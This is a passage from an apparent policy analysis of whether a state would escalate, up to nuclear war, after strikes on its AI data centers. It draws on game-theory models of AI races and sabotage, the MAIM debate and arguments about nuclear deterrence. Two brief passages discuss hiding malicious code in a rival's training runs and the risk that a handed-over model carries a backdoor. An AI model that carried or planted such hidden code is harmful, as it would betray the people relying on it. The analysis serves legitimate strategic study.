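| 60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no value is enough |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no value is enough |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no value is enough |

Belief in decisive AGI matters a great deal in some rows and not at all in others. A leader who is certain that AGI will be decisive, with p equal to 1 and L at 60, still needs each percentage point of added nuclear risk to bring more than about 1.7 points of protection from subjection. If p is 0.5, each point has to bring more than 3.3. But if the risk of nuclear war seems to be only 2 percent, even a leader who thinks AGI will probably not be decisive could favor escalation.

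L is a personal judgment. Fearon, who thinks a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion by a much richer rival, would presumably set it low. A dictator who expected subjection to lead to his execution might set it above 100, and would then accept more than one point of nuclear risk for each point of protection. What real leaders believe about p is a separate, empirical question.

The inequality has no term for misperception or entanglement, and its left side can exceed its right without either. In the desert campus case, a leader could estimate p, g and r correctly and still find escalation worthwhile. Misperception could distort any of these estimates, and entanglement would add a reason to act if the strike had weakened the nuclear forces.

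### Factors outside the calculation

The inequality compares escalation with doing nothing, but a real government would have other options. Suppose covert sabotage of the attacker's program would improve the odds by 0.2 and add only 0.01 to the risk of nuclear war. Open escalation, with g at 0.3 and r at 0.1, would improve the odds by another 0.1 but add another 0.09 to the risk. The left side of the inequality is then at most 6 and the right side is 9, so even a convinced leader should choose sabotage. Rebuilding in a hardened site or negotiating could also be better than escalation. Escalation is the best choice only if these alternatives look much worse.

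The inequality also leaves out the attacker's response. If the attacker believes in decisive AGI as firmly as the victim does, it will probably fight harder to protect its program, which makes r larger. In the first row of the table, doubling r to 0.2 removes the case for escalation. The victim's belief may make escalation more attractive while the attacker's belief makes it more dangerous, and the inequality can't show which effect is greater because it fixes r in advance.

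The calculation also leaves out several gains and losses. Retaliation might deter further strikes even if AGI turned out to be unimportant, which would be a reason to escalate at any value of p. But escalation could also kill enormous numbers of people even if the war stayed conventional.

Domestic politics could also affect whether a leader escalates. In another of Powell's models, one faction governs a country and another wants to replace it. Both countries would do better to settle, but the governing faction may still choose to fight if fighting and winning would improve its chances of staying in power. A president who expected to lose office for accepting the destruction of the national AI program might escalate even though the country as a whole would be better off if he didn't.

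Finally, the calculation includes only one drawback of restraint, the risk of subjection. Powell shows that a state may prefer war even if it can deter its rival, because it would have to keep paying for deterrence forever. He cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack by staying constantly ready to inflict greater losses, but he worried that if this went on indefinitely "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States did not start that war. A government that had to guard or bury all its data centers for decades might reason similarly, though the expense would have to be very large to compare with the risk of nuclear war.

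### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

Burdette and Demelash's RAND study uses a broader framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive attack. The beliefs they single out correspond fairly closely to parts of the theory. Military dominance and explosive growth make subjection worse, so they increase L. Rapid change concentrates the shift in power into a short period, which is when Powell expects bargaining to fail. Durability also has a large effect on L, because if the advantage ends when the second state reaches AGI a few months after the first, the loser has a few bad months and then recovers.

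*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines what AGI would mean politically if rapid technical progress continued, not whether it will continue. They apply their variables to three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. This is fairly reassuring, because the analysis assumes that progress toward AGI stays rapid. But it concerns the decision to attack first, and a government that has already lost data centers is no longer starting from peace.

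Their other main result is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which makes sense in Powell's terms. A state that has AGI is at its strongest and will lose that position when a rival catches up. It may also think AGI will protect it in the war, and so expect the war to destroy a smaller share of its wealth. A state trying to stop a rival's unfinished project lacks that protection and can't be certain the project would succeed.

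An attack by a state with AGI would raise p for the victim, because the attacker's behavior would suggest that AGI matters and its leaders might already be using AGI to make demands. It would also lower g, because escalation would probably do less to improve the victim's odds against an opponent that already had AGI. A leader in this position could be certain that AGI was decisive and still conclude that fighting was pointless.

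Clark sees a dilemma in the RAND findings. If belief in AGI's importance makes preventive attack more likely, explaining that importance to governments could increase the danger. The obvious reply is that it would be crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but Clark doesn't think this fully answers the problem. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence that the belief affects what people recommend. It reports that exercise participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive government response. However, recommending aggression in an exercise is very different from accepting a risk of nuclear war.

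### Models of racing and sabotage

Belief in a decisive advantage also affects how fast leaders choose to develop AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this choice as a game between two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

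If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added dangers, which include misuse, loss of control of the AI and conflict between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains, before the cost, by accelerating while the other does not. When the gain exceeds the cost, each country does best by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they kept to the baseline pace. When the cost is greater, the countries face a coordination game. Neither then has reason to accelerate if the other keeps to the baseline pace, but both will accelerate if each expects the other to.

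Suppose winning is worth 100 (A), losing is worth 40 (B), and accelerating costs 15 (c). The two sides have equal chances if they make the same choice, but a side that holds back while its rival accelerates has only a 0.3 chance of winning (x). The gain from accelerating alone is 12, which is less than the cost, so restraint is possible. If leaders decide that the loser will be at the winner's mercy and reduce B to 5, the gain rises to 19. That exceeds the cost, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This happens only because leaders think worse of second place, since the technology and its dangers are unchanged.

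Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each. Call the chance that it does not arrive in a given round q. Until it does, each country earns C per round if both keep to the baseline pace, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If countries choose a pace and stay with it, restraint is stable when

((1 − q)/q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

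In the example with B at 5, the part in square brackets is 4. C then has to exceed F by more than about 0.44 if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10 percent, and by more than 4, or nine times as much, if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore much harder to maintain when AGI seems close. Countries can do better by threatening to accelerate permanently after any cheating. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can keep both at the baseline pace, as long as joint restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than joint acceleration would.

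The model does not include sabotage or attacks. War enters only as part of the cost c, and each government decides only how fast to work. On this logic, a leader who believed in a decisive advantage and had lost a data center would rebuild as quickly as possible, which need not involve escalation. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs, information and perceptions, but a strike on one of them would make at least their payoffs unequal. Abraham and colleagues say future work could allow for unequal payoffs and differing perceptions.

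Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game that includes sabotage. In the basic, one-round version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the option of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the game includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI that doesn't act as its makers intended, or the spread of AGI to others.

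In a prisoner's dilemma over sabotage, each state has reason to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does. A strike therefore gives the victim no new motive, and its retaliation might just be sabotage it would have carried out anyway. Explaining why the victim would escalate to large missile attacks or nuclear threats requires something closer to the versions of the game with wonder weapons and preemptive strikes.

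Repeated rounds can support restraint in one of the two RAND papers but make matters worse in the other. This may be partly because a threat to punish cheating works only while punishment is still possible. A government that expects a wonder weapon to end the contest soon has little reason to care about later rounds. In both papers, shared danger favors cooperation, so a leader's fear that AGI could destroy everyone might partly offset the fear that a rival will get it first.

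### When better information makes a race more dangerous

These models mostly give both sides the same information. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much states know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much to spend on safety, which slows its progress. The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely this is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

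In one formal model of a race between states, the race is decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. This is narrower than decisive strategic advantage because it concerns who wins the race, not how much the winner gains. A lead of half a unit gives the leader about a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a state suffers when its rival wins safely. At maximum enmity, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. A leader who thinks that AGI will permanently settle who dominates would be near that maximum. In the version of the model where neither state knows its own capability, higher enmity leads both to invest less in safety.

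More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of each side's capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the one ahead has less need to hurry. If they learn they are close together, they cut safety drastically, because a small extra effort might win. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. In highly decisive races the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

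Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American choice of speed over safety in the race for the atomic bomb partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Better intelligence would have helped in that case because Germany was not close to a bomb. It might not help after a strike on a leading AI program if the damage brought the leader level with its rival and both could see this in satellite images.

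The model applies to escalation only by analogy, because its disaster is an accident with the technology and neither state can attack the other. Still, it is a reason not to assume that accurate information would calm a government after a strike. If its leaders thought a lead of a few weeks would decide the race, learning that the attacker was exactly level with them could make them more willing to take risks.

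## What a state whose data centers were hit could gain by escalating

Even leaders willing to take risks need to think that escalation would achieve something. In the inequality above, g is how much escalation would improve the state's odds of avoiding subjection. That depends on what force can still accomplish after a strike.

The usual reasons for a preventive attack don't settle whether a state would gain by escalating after its data centers were hit. A state considering a preventive attack might be able to destroy a rival's intact program, but a state that has just been hit has a damaged program of its own and an opponent who expects retaliation. Even if its leaders conclude that they should have attacked first, they might find nothing useful to attack now.

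### Leading and trailing victims

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing capacity and the trailing country has 60. The trailing country destroys 40 of the leader's units, leaving both with 60. If the leader then destroys 40 units in return, it is ahead by 60 to 20, a bigger ratio than before the fighting. Now suppose instead that the leader attacks first and cuts the trailing country from 60 units to 20. If the trailing country destroys 40 units in return, it is still behind by 60 to 20. It would have to destroy 80 to draw level. Computing capacity is a crude measure of progress toward AGI, but the example shows why the same retaliation could be worth much more to one victim than to another.

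A leading state that loses some data centers still has its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its best models. It mostly needs time to resume work without being hit again. It may also be able to satisfy the attacker, since a trailing state that fears domination might settle for parity. Delaney suggests that Washington could present a slowdown as a response to its own worries about AI safety, so that it looks less like submission to Beijing.

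A trailing state attacked by a rival guarding a monopoly on AGI has worse options. The rival can copy its AGI's files, so bombing its data centers would limit how many copies it could run but might not eliminate the system. The trailing state still has its nuclear weapons, but its leaders may fear that these will not protect it for much longer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their models. They are describing a state that has not yet been attacked, and an attack on its data centers could make it more desperate.

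A state whose data centers were hit might do better to steal a rival's model than to go to war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model under current security conditions. A commenter on their essay who defends MAIM counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. The state would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and the strikes may have left it with too few.

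### Destroying the attacker's AI capacity

The most obvious aim is to damage the attacker's AI program in return. The victim would have to find the important facilities, reach them and do enough damage that the attacker does not recover first. Mazarr's doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons applies to retaliation too. If he is right, the original attacker probably left much of the victim's capacity intact, which gives the victim less reason for desperate measures.

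Nuclear weapons could do more. The most extreme attack Delaney considers is a set of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a huge area. He thinks a small number could set AI development back by years. He is discussing how China might stop the United States, but a victim with nuclear missiles could do the same to its attacker. The attacker's government would be unlikely to see the loss of its national power grid as a limited move in an AI race, so the most effective method is also the most likely to start a nuclear war.

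The victim could also try to make the attacker distrust its own models. Delaney notes that a saboteur might hide malicious code in a rival's training runs, or might only claim to have done so. A government that suspected its models contained hidden instructions would be reluctant to use them for military planning. Either tactic could, at little risk of war, reduce the attacker's advantage until its engineers showed that the models were clean.

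### Stopping further strikes

If the attacker plans to strike again, the victim could hit the air bases, missile launchers or ships the attacker would use. This works only if the attacker has few such weapons or needs particular bases, but a major nuclear power has many ways to hit a building. It works even less well against cyberattacks, which don't depend on a few vulnerable bases.

Some of the attacker's bases and command networks may also serve its nuclear forces, so a deliberate attack on them could lead to the inadvertent escalation that Posen and Acton describe.

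Protection from further strikes is most valuable to a leading state that has almost built superintelligence. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. If the leaders of a state whose data centers were hit thought they needed only three more months, they might consider a campaign against the attacker's bases worthwhile even if it held off further strikes for only that long. The same campaign would achieve very little if they thought they needed three more years.

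The victim could also protect its program without attacking anyone, by moving training to other sites or improving its air defenses. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. A state that had already done this would have less to gain from hitting the attacker's bases. But a state that had concentrated its work in a few exposed campuses could not fix that within a week of the first strike.

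### Raising the shared risk of nuclear war

The Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling explained how a nuclear threat could work even if carrying it out would be suicidal. A government can put its nuclear forces on alert or send its ships close to the enemy's, knowing that events might get out of control, and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. It can do this without threatening to start a nuclear war. This is brinkmanship, a test of which side will accept more risk.

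A state whose data centers were hit could use the danger created by escalating to demand a settlement. The danger would have to be real, and the attacker would have to believe that conceding would end it. The victim would also have to be willing to bear more risk than the attacker, enough that the attacker gives way first.

A simplified version of this contest shows how the stakes affect it. Nuclear war is still a loss of 100 and subjection a loss of 60, and a government that holds out gets what it wants unless war occurs. It should therefore hold out as long as the probability of war is less than its loss from conceding divided by 100. A victim that expects subjection if it concedes should tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent. If the attacker would lose only a modest advantage by conceding, such as a loss of 20, it should give way once the risk passes 20 percent, so the victim can prevail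 by raising the risk above that level.

But an attacker that feared AGI enough to bomb a nuclear power may also believe that conceding would mean being subjugated. It would then also accept a risk of up to 60 percent, and the victim's belief that the stakes are decisive would give it no bargaining advantage. The two governments could reach a very high risk before either gave way.

Leaders could also come to accept a high risk of war gradually. If each move carries a 5 percent chance of war, fourteen moves carry a cumulative chance of about 51 percent. But a leader who has made thirteen moves without a war may consider only the 5 percent risk of the next one, and find it no harder to justify than the first.

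The original strike is evidence about the attacker, but it is hard to interpret. Bombing a nuclear-armed country suggests a high tolerance for risk, in which case further threats may not work. But the attacker may have struck because it expected the victim to back down. Delaney points out that China would be less likely to sabotage American projects if it expected the United States to escalate strongly. If the attacker wrongly expected the victim to back down, a fairly modest response might change its mind. The victim's leaders might have only a few days to decide which explanation was right.

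What the victim could gain also depends on what it demands. A leading state that insists on finishing its project without further attacks is asking the attacker to accept the outcome the strikes were meant to prevent. A verified halt by both sides would be easier to accept. A trailing state facing an AGI monopoly could demand a copy of the model, which its rival couldn't easily take back later. This would partly avoid the commitment problem, although the trailing state would have to trust that the copy wasn't a worse version or one with a backdoor.

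Brinkmanship also makes it harder to separate deliberate from unintended escalation. The victim deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither side would choose, and uses that risk to put pressure on its opponent. It might therefore rely on misperception and entanglement to frighten the opponent even if neither influenced its own decision to escalate. This pressure may be weaker than it looks if Blainey is right that hardly any wars are accidental. But if Posen is right about how conventional operations can become nuclear, both the pressure and the chance of disaster are real.

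### Deterring the next attack

Retaliation could help a state deter further strikes even if it recovers nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. The state making the threat has to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to responding if the other side crosses it. Retaliating for the loss of one data center would make a government's threat to retaliate for the loss of another more believable.

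For the threat to work, the attacker must also be able to tolerate leaving the victim alone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar problem with MAIM itself in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting an AI program is about as bad for a state as suffering an attack on it, because the state loses the program either way. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop. The victim's threats could fail for much the same reason. If the attacker thinks it will be subjugated unless it strikes again, the prospect of losing more air bases or data centers may not deter it.

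The victim could make its threat more effective by offering to limit its own AI program if the attacks stop. It would also have to keep some retaliation in reserve, because destroying every target it could reach in its first reply would leave the attacker with less to lose from continuing.

### When rebuilding would be better than war

A strong objection to these arguments is that escalation may be pointless however much damage the strike did. If the strike only delayed the state's AGI program, rebuilding is probably better than risking a nuclear war, and if it ended the state's chance of winning the race, a war may not restore that chance.

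The objection is weakest between these extremes, where escalation could still help. Suppose replacing the lost capacity takes eighteen months. If the victim's leaders expect the attacker to reach AGI in four years, they have time to rebuild. If they expect it next week, they probably can't stop it by force. But if they expect it in a year, rebuilding would take too long, while an attack on the rival's program might delay AGI enough to matter.

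How often a victim would have reason to escalate depends partly on how quickly its program can recover. Wildeford and Delaney note that states can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere, and that AI development increasingly doesn't require centralized sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply of the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. If they are right, an attacker that also cut off the victim's chip supply could make rebuilding too slow to be an alternative to escalation. More thorough sabotage would then do more to stop the program but would also give the victim a stronger motive to escalate.

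Governments would also struggle to tell whether they were in the middle case, because they would have to predict AGI's arrival to within a year or so. This uncertainty favors waiting, since a state that starts rebuilding can still escalate later if its rival pulls ahead, but it can't undo a war. Waiting is less attractive if leaders think AGI will soon neutralize their nuclear weapons, because they may not be able to escalate later.

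The objection also assumes that the attacker will allow the victim to rebuild. If the attacker bombs each replacement data center before the chips arrive, the victim loses its program for as long as the bombing continues. Rebuilding would then depend on better defenses, a settlement or successful deterrence, and a leader might consider some escalation necessary to get any of them.

### Whether sabotage can stay limited

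Supporters of MAIM expect states to halt rival AI projects that threaten them well before missiles become necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend mild interventions at first, followed by stronger ones if the rival continues. They want states to threaten sabotage in response to especially dangerous activities, above all an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research. The victim could then stop the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. Delaney also thinks China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time for negotiation.

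A government that knew who had ruined a training run could plausibly keep quiet to avoid public pressure to respond. That is much less plausible after a missile strike, which a government can't easily hide from its citizens or describe as a technical problem.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that even cyberattacks would be safe. They say the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect the danger to be even greater after a missile strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard AI training as normal and a missile attack on a data center as outrageous, so a victim that shared this view would be unlikely to accept the attack as reasonable enforcement of a limit on AI.

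Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress hard for rivals to assess. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-understood limits. It might prevent an attack, but if it failed, the president would have to either retaliate massively or admit that the promise was a bluff, which would make restraint harder to choose.

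Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry more about how the two sides would monitor each other. In a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes, they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which neither side could tell when the other was about to become dangerous. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first futile, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first.

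Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward early or mistaken attacks. They say inspections and discussions about red lines could reduce that pressure. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive," arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect norms to change as more officials understand the danger.

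MAIM's defenders say that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it doesn't require retaliation or even attribution. A state sabotages a project because it finds the project threatening, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage rivals even if nobody learns who did it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of nuclear deterrence, but it only addresses how sabotage discourages AI development. The victim may still retaliate, even if the attacker's strategy doesn't require it. The appeal to self-defense has a similar weakness, since a government that considers its own intentions peaceful will probably not agree that its rival had to bomb its data centers.

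Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. As an example, they note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without specifying how destructive, and that no rival seems interested in testing the threshold. This example helps the critics, because if fear of nuclear escalation helps protect the American power grid, it could also protect a large AI data center or the power station next to it. Vague red lines, which are meant to discourage AI racing, might then discourage states from sabotaging AI projects.

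The strategy also has no set end point if the victim refuses to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when a rival keeps hardening its project despite repeated interventions, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps." They think no state would persist in practice once it expected such a response. If they are wrong, the attacker must either allow the project to continue or use more force. So their case is fairly good for covert sabotage against a government willing to compromise, but much weaker for strikes on one that believes compromise means subjection.

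### The exchange of September 2026

On August 27, 2026, CNAS published a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers the choices facing Washington and Beijing as one or both acquire it. He recommends, among other things, that officials rehearse the decision to keep China from building AGI, including what would justify American action and what form it would take.

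The possible interventions include strikes on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI, even before China has completed it. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes describing these strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes also writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

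At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected that attacking Chinese data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies most clearly to preventive strikes, in which the United States would be acting on a forecast.

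The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin responded on September 5. Hu used to edit the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, but he does not speak for the Chinese government. As yam News reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he argued that China should treat an American military attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. He also called for China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he considers its ultimate card in a military confrontation. He said he did not want a war and was trying to make the consequences of an attack severe enough to prevent one.

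Neither man was announcing policy. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a critical article on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argues that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

Hu's argument is mainly about deterrence and doesn't depend on AGI being decisive. He could make the same threat over an attack on Chinese shipyards. His argument is therefore little evidence of whether belief in a decisive AGI advantage would cause China to escalate, but it shows that a prominent commentator can publicly argue for striking the American homeland without mentioning a permanent loss of power.

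In Stokes's scenario, China would be at or near AGI and the United States would be trying to stop it. After a strike, Chinese leaders would probably still have their researchers and some of their computing capacity. Attacks on American bases in Asia might slow further strikes, and attacks on American data centers might prevent the United States from catching up. Hitting other targets in the United States would do much less for China's AI program. If Hu's threat had failed to prevent the first strike, the main reasons to carry it out would be to prevent another or to frighten Washington into a settlement. Both would depend on American leaders being less determined than their decision to attack suggested.

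## Whether AGI would be decisive, and whether the truth matters

So far, p has been a leader's own estimate of the probability that AGI will be decisive. Researchers disagree sharply about what that estimate should be. Several political scientists who study war think it should be low. If they are right, a government that risked nuclear war to stay in the AGI race would be doing so for little expected benefit. It might do so anyway, because leaders act on their own estimates.

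### How AGI might bring lasting dominance

The argument that AGI would be decisive usually begins with AI research. Once AI can do most of that research itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that the runner-up never closes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes this claimed shift as a "phase change", after which the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it. Most technological leads shrink as rivals catch up, so the argument depends on an AGI lead being an exception.

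*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, made an early and forceful case that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Its main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to open up a similar gap very quickly.

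He also expects automated labor to push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. Its factories could then make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage its nuclear forces, and the winner could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The winner's dominance might also be permanent, because a dictator with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection would have no coup or uprising to fear. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow these developments, but he doesn't think the leader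 would need godlike capabilities to win.

Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate a more cautious version in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon." His example is a cyber capability so good at finding weaknesses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike," after which the victim can't strike back through cyberspace. But a country that lost its networks would still be very dangerous to attack if it kept its submarines.

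These claims cover three of the four capabilities on Mueller's list: irresistible attack, defense against nuclear weapons and explosive growth. The fourth, propaganda that can reprogram a rival's politics, has fewer defenders. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon calls it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He instead expects more distrust and division, which could still do a country a lot of harm.

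### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

The same chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, contains the most detailed reply to the case that AGI would be decisive. Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. A laggard in the growth example above, with an economy a tenth the size of its rival's, would be far better placed than North Korea is now.

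A state with AGI could escape this condition only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers (some perhaps in the air) and buried stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, its chance of destroying all of them is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, it rises to 82 percent. Real failures would not be independent, since one good decoy might fool every sensor of the same type, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the overall odds reliably.

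*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, has a formula that shows why those odds matter. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With D at 100 and I at 1, success has to be worth about 12 if π is 0.9, 102 if π is 0.5, and more than 600 if π is 0.13. The paper then treats the AGI race as a different kind of contest, in which the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser has no credible second strike. Fearon disputes this. If the loser's submarines are still at sea, the formula for the nuclear standoff still applies after one side has AGI.

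The state without AGI can also make the attacker's job harder by building decoys, which give the attacker more objects to track and tell apart. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer. The state can also keep its command systems off outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them. Submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if AGI made the oceans transparent.

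Fearon finds missile defense even less promising. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can accompany them. Even if interceptors became nearly perfect, a state could deliver its bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's cities ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

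Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner limited leverage over a nuclear state. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the sides bid by accepting risk. AGI would make its owner stronger, but the result of such a confrontation depends at least as much on how much each side cares.

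This argument does not rule out serious losses. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and Fearon accepts that whoever first exploits AGI in battle may take territory that is not vital to a nuclear rival. His argument also concerns nuclear forces designed to survive an attack. If AGI weakened an existing arsenal faster than its owner could disperse it or add decoys, there might be a dangerous period before these countermeasures worked. He admits that the arms race needed to restore deterrence would itself be dangerous.

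### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

In the best recent counterargument, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending contest, but would win it if AI took over most of the design and production work and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead might be able to track submarines using radar satellites, lasers and underwater drones, and to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate warheads with smaller yields could hold the death toll to tens of thousands, which he thinks might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

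Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs by a factor of ten, but cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would take a factor of a hundred. A tenfold cut would bring it only to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and cheap decoys would then return the advantage to the side firing missiles. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for between about half and 70 percent of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would reduce costs by a factor of two or three, so the remaining savings would have to come from cheaper components and assembly. He expects some savings there, since a $100,000 device for orienting a satellite may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, and he thinks defense contractors have more overhead to cut.

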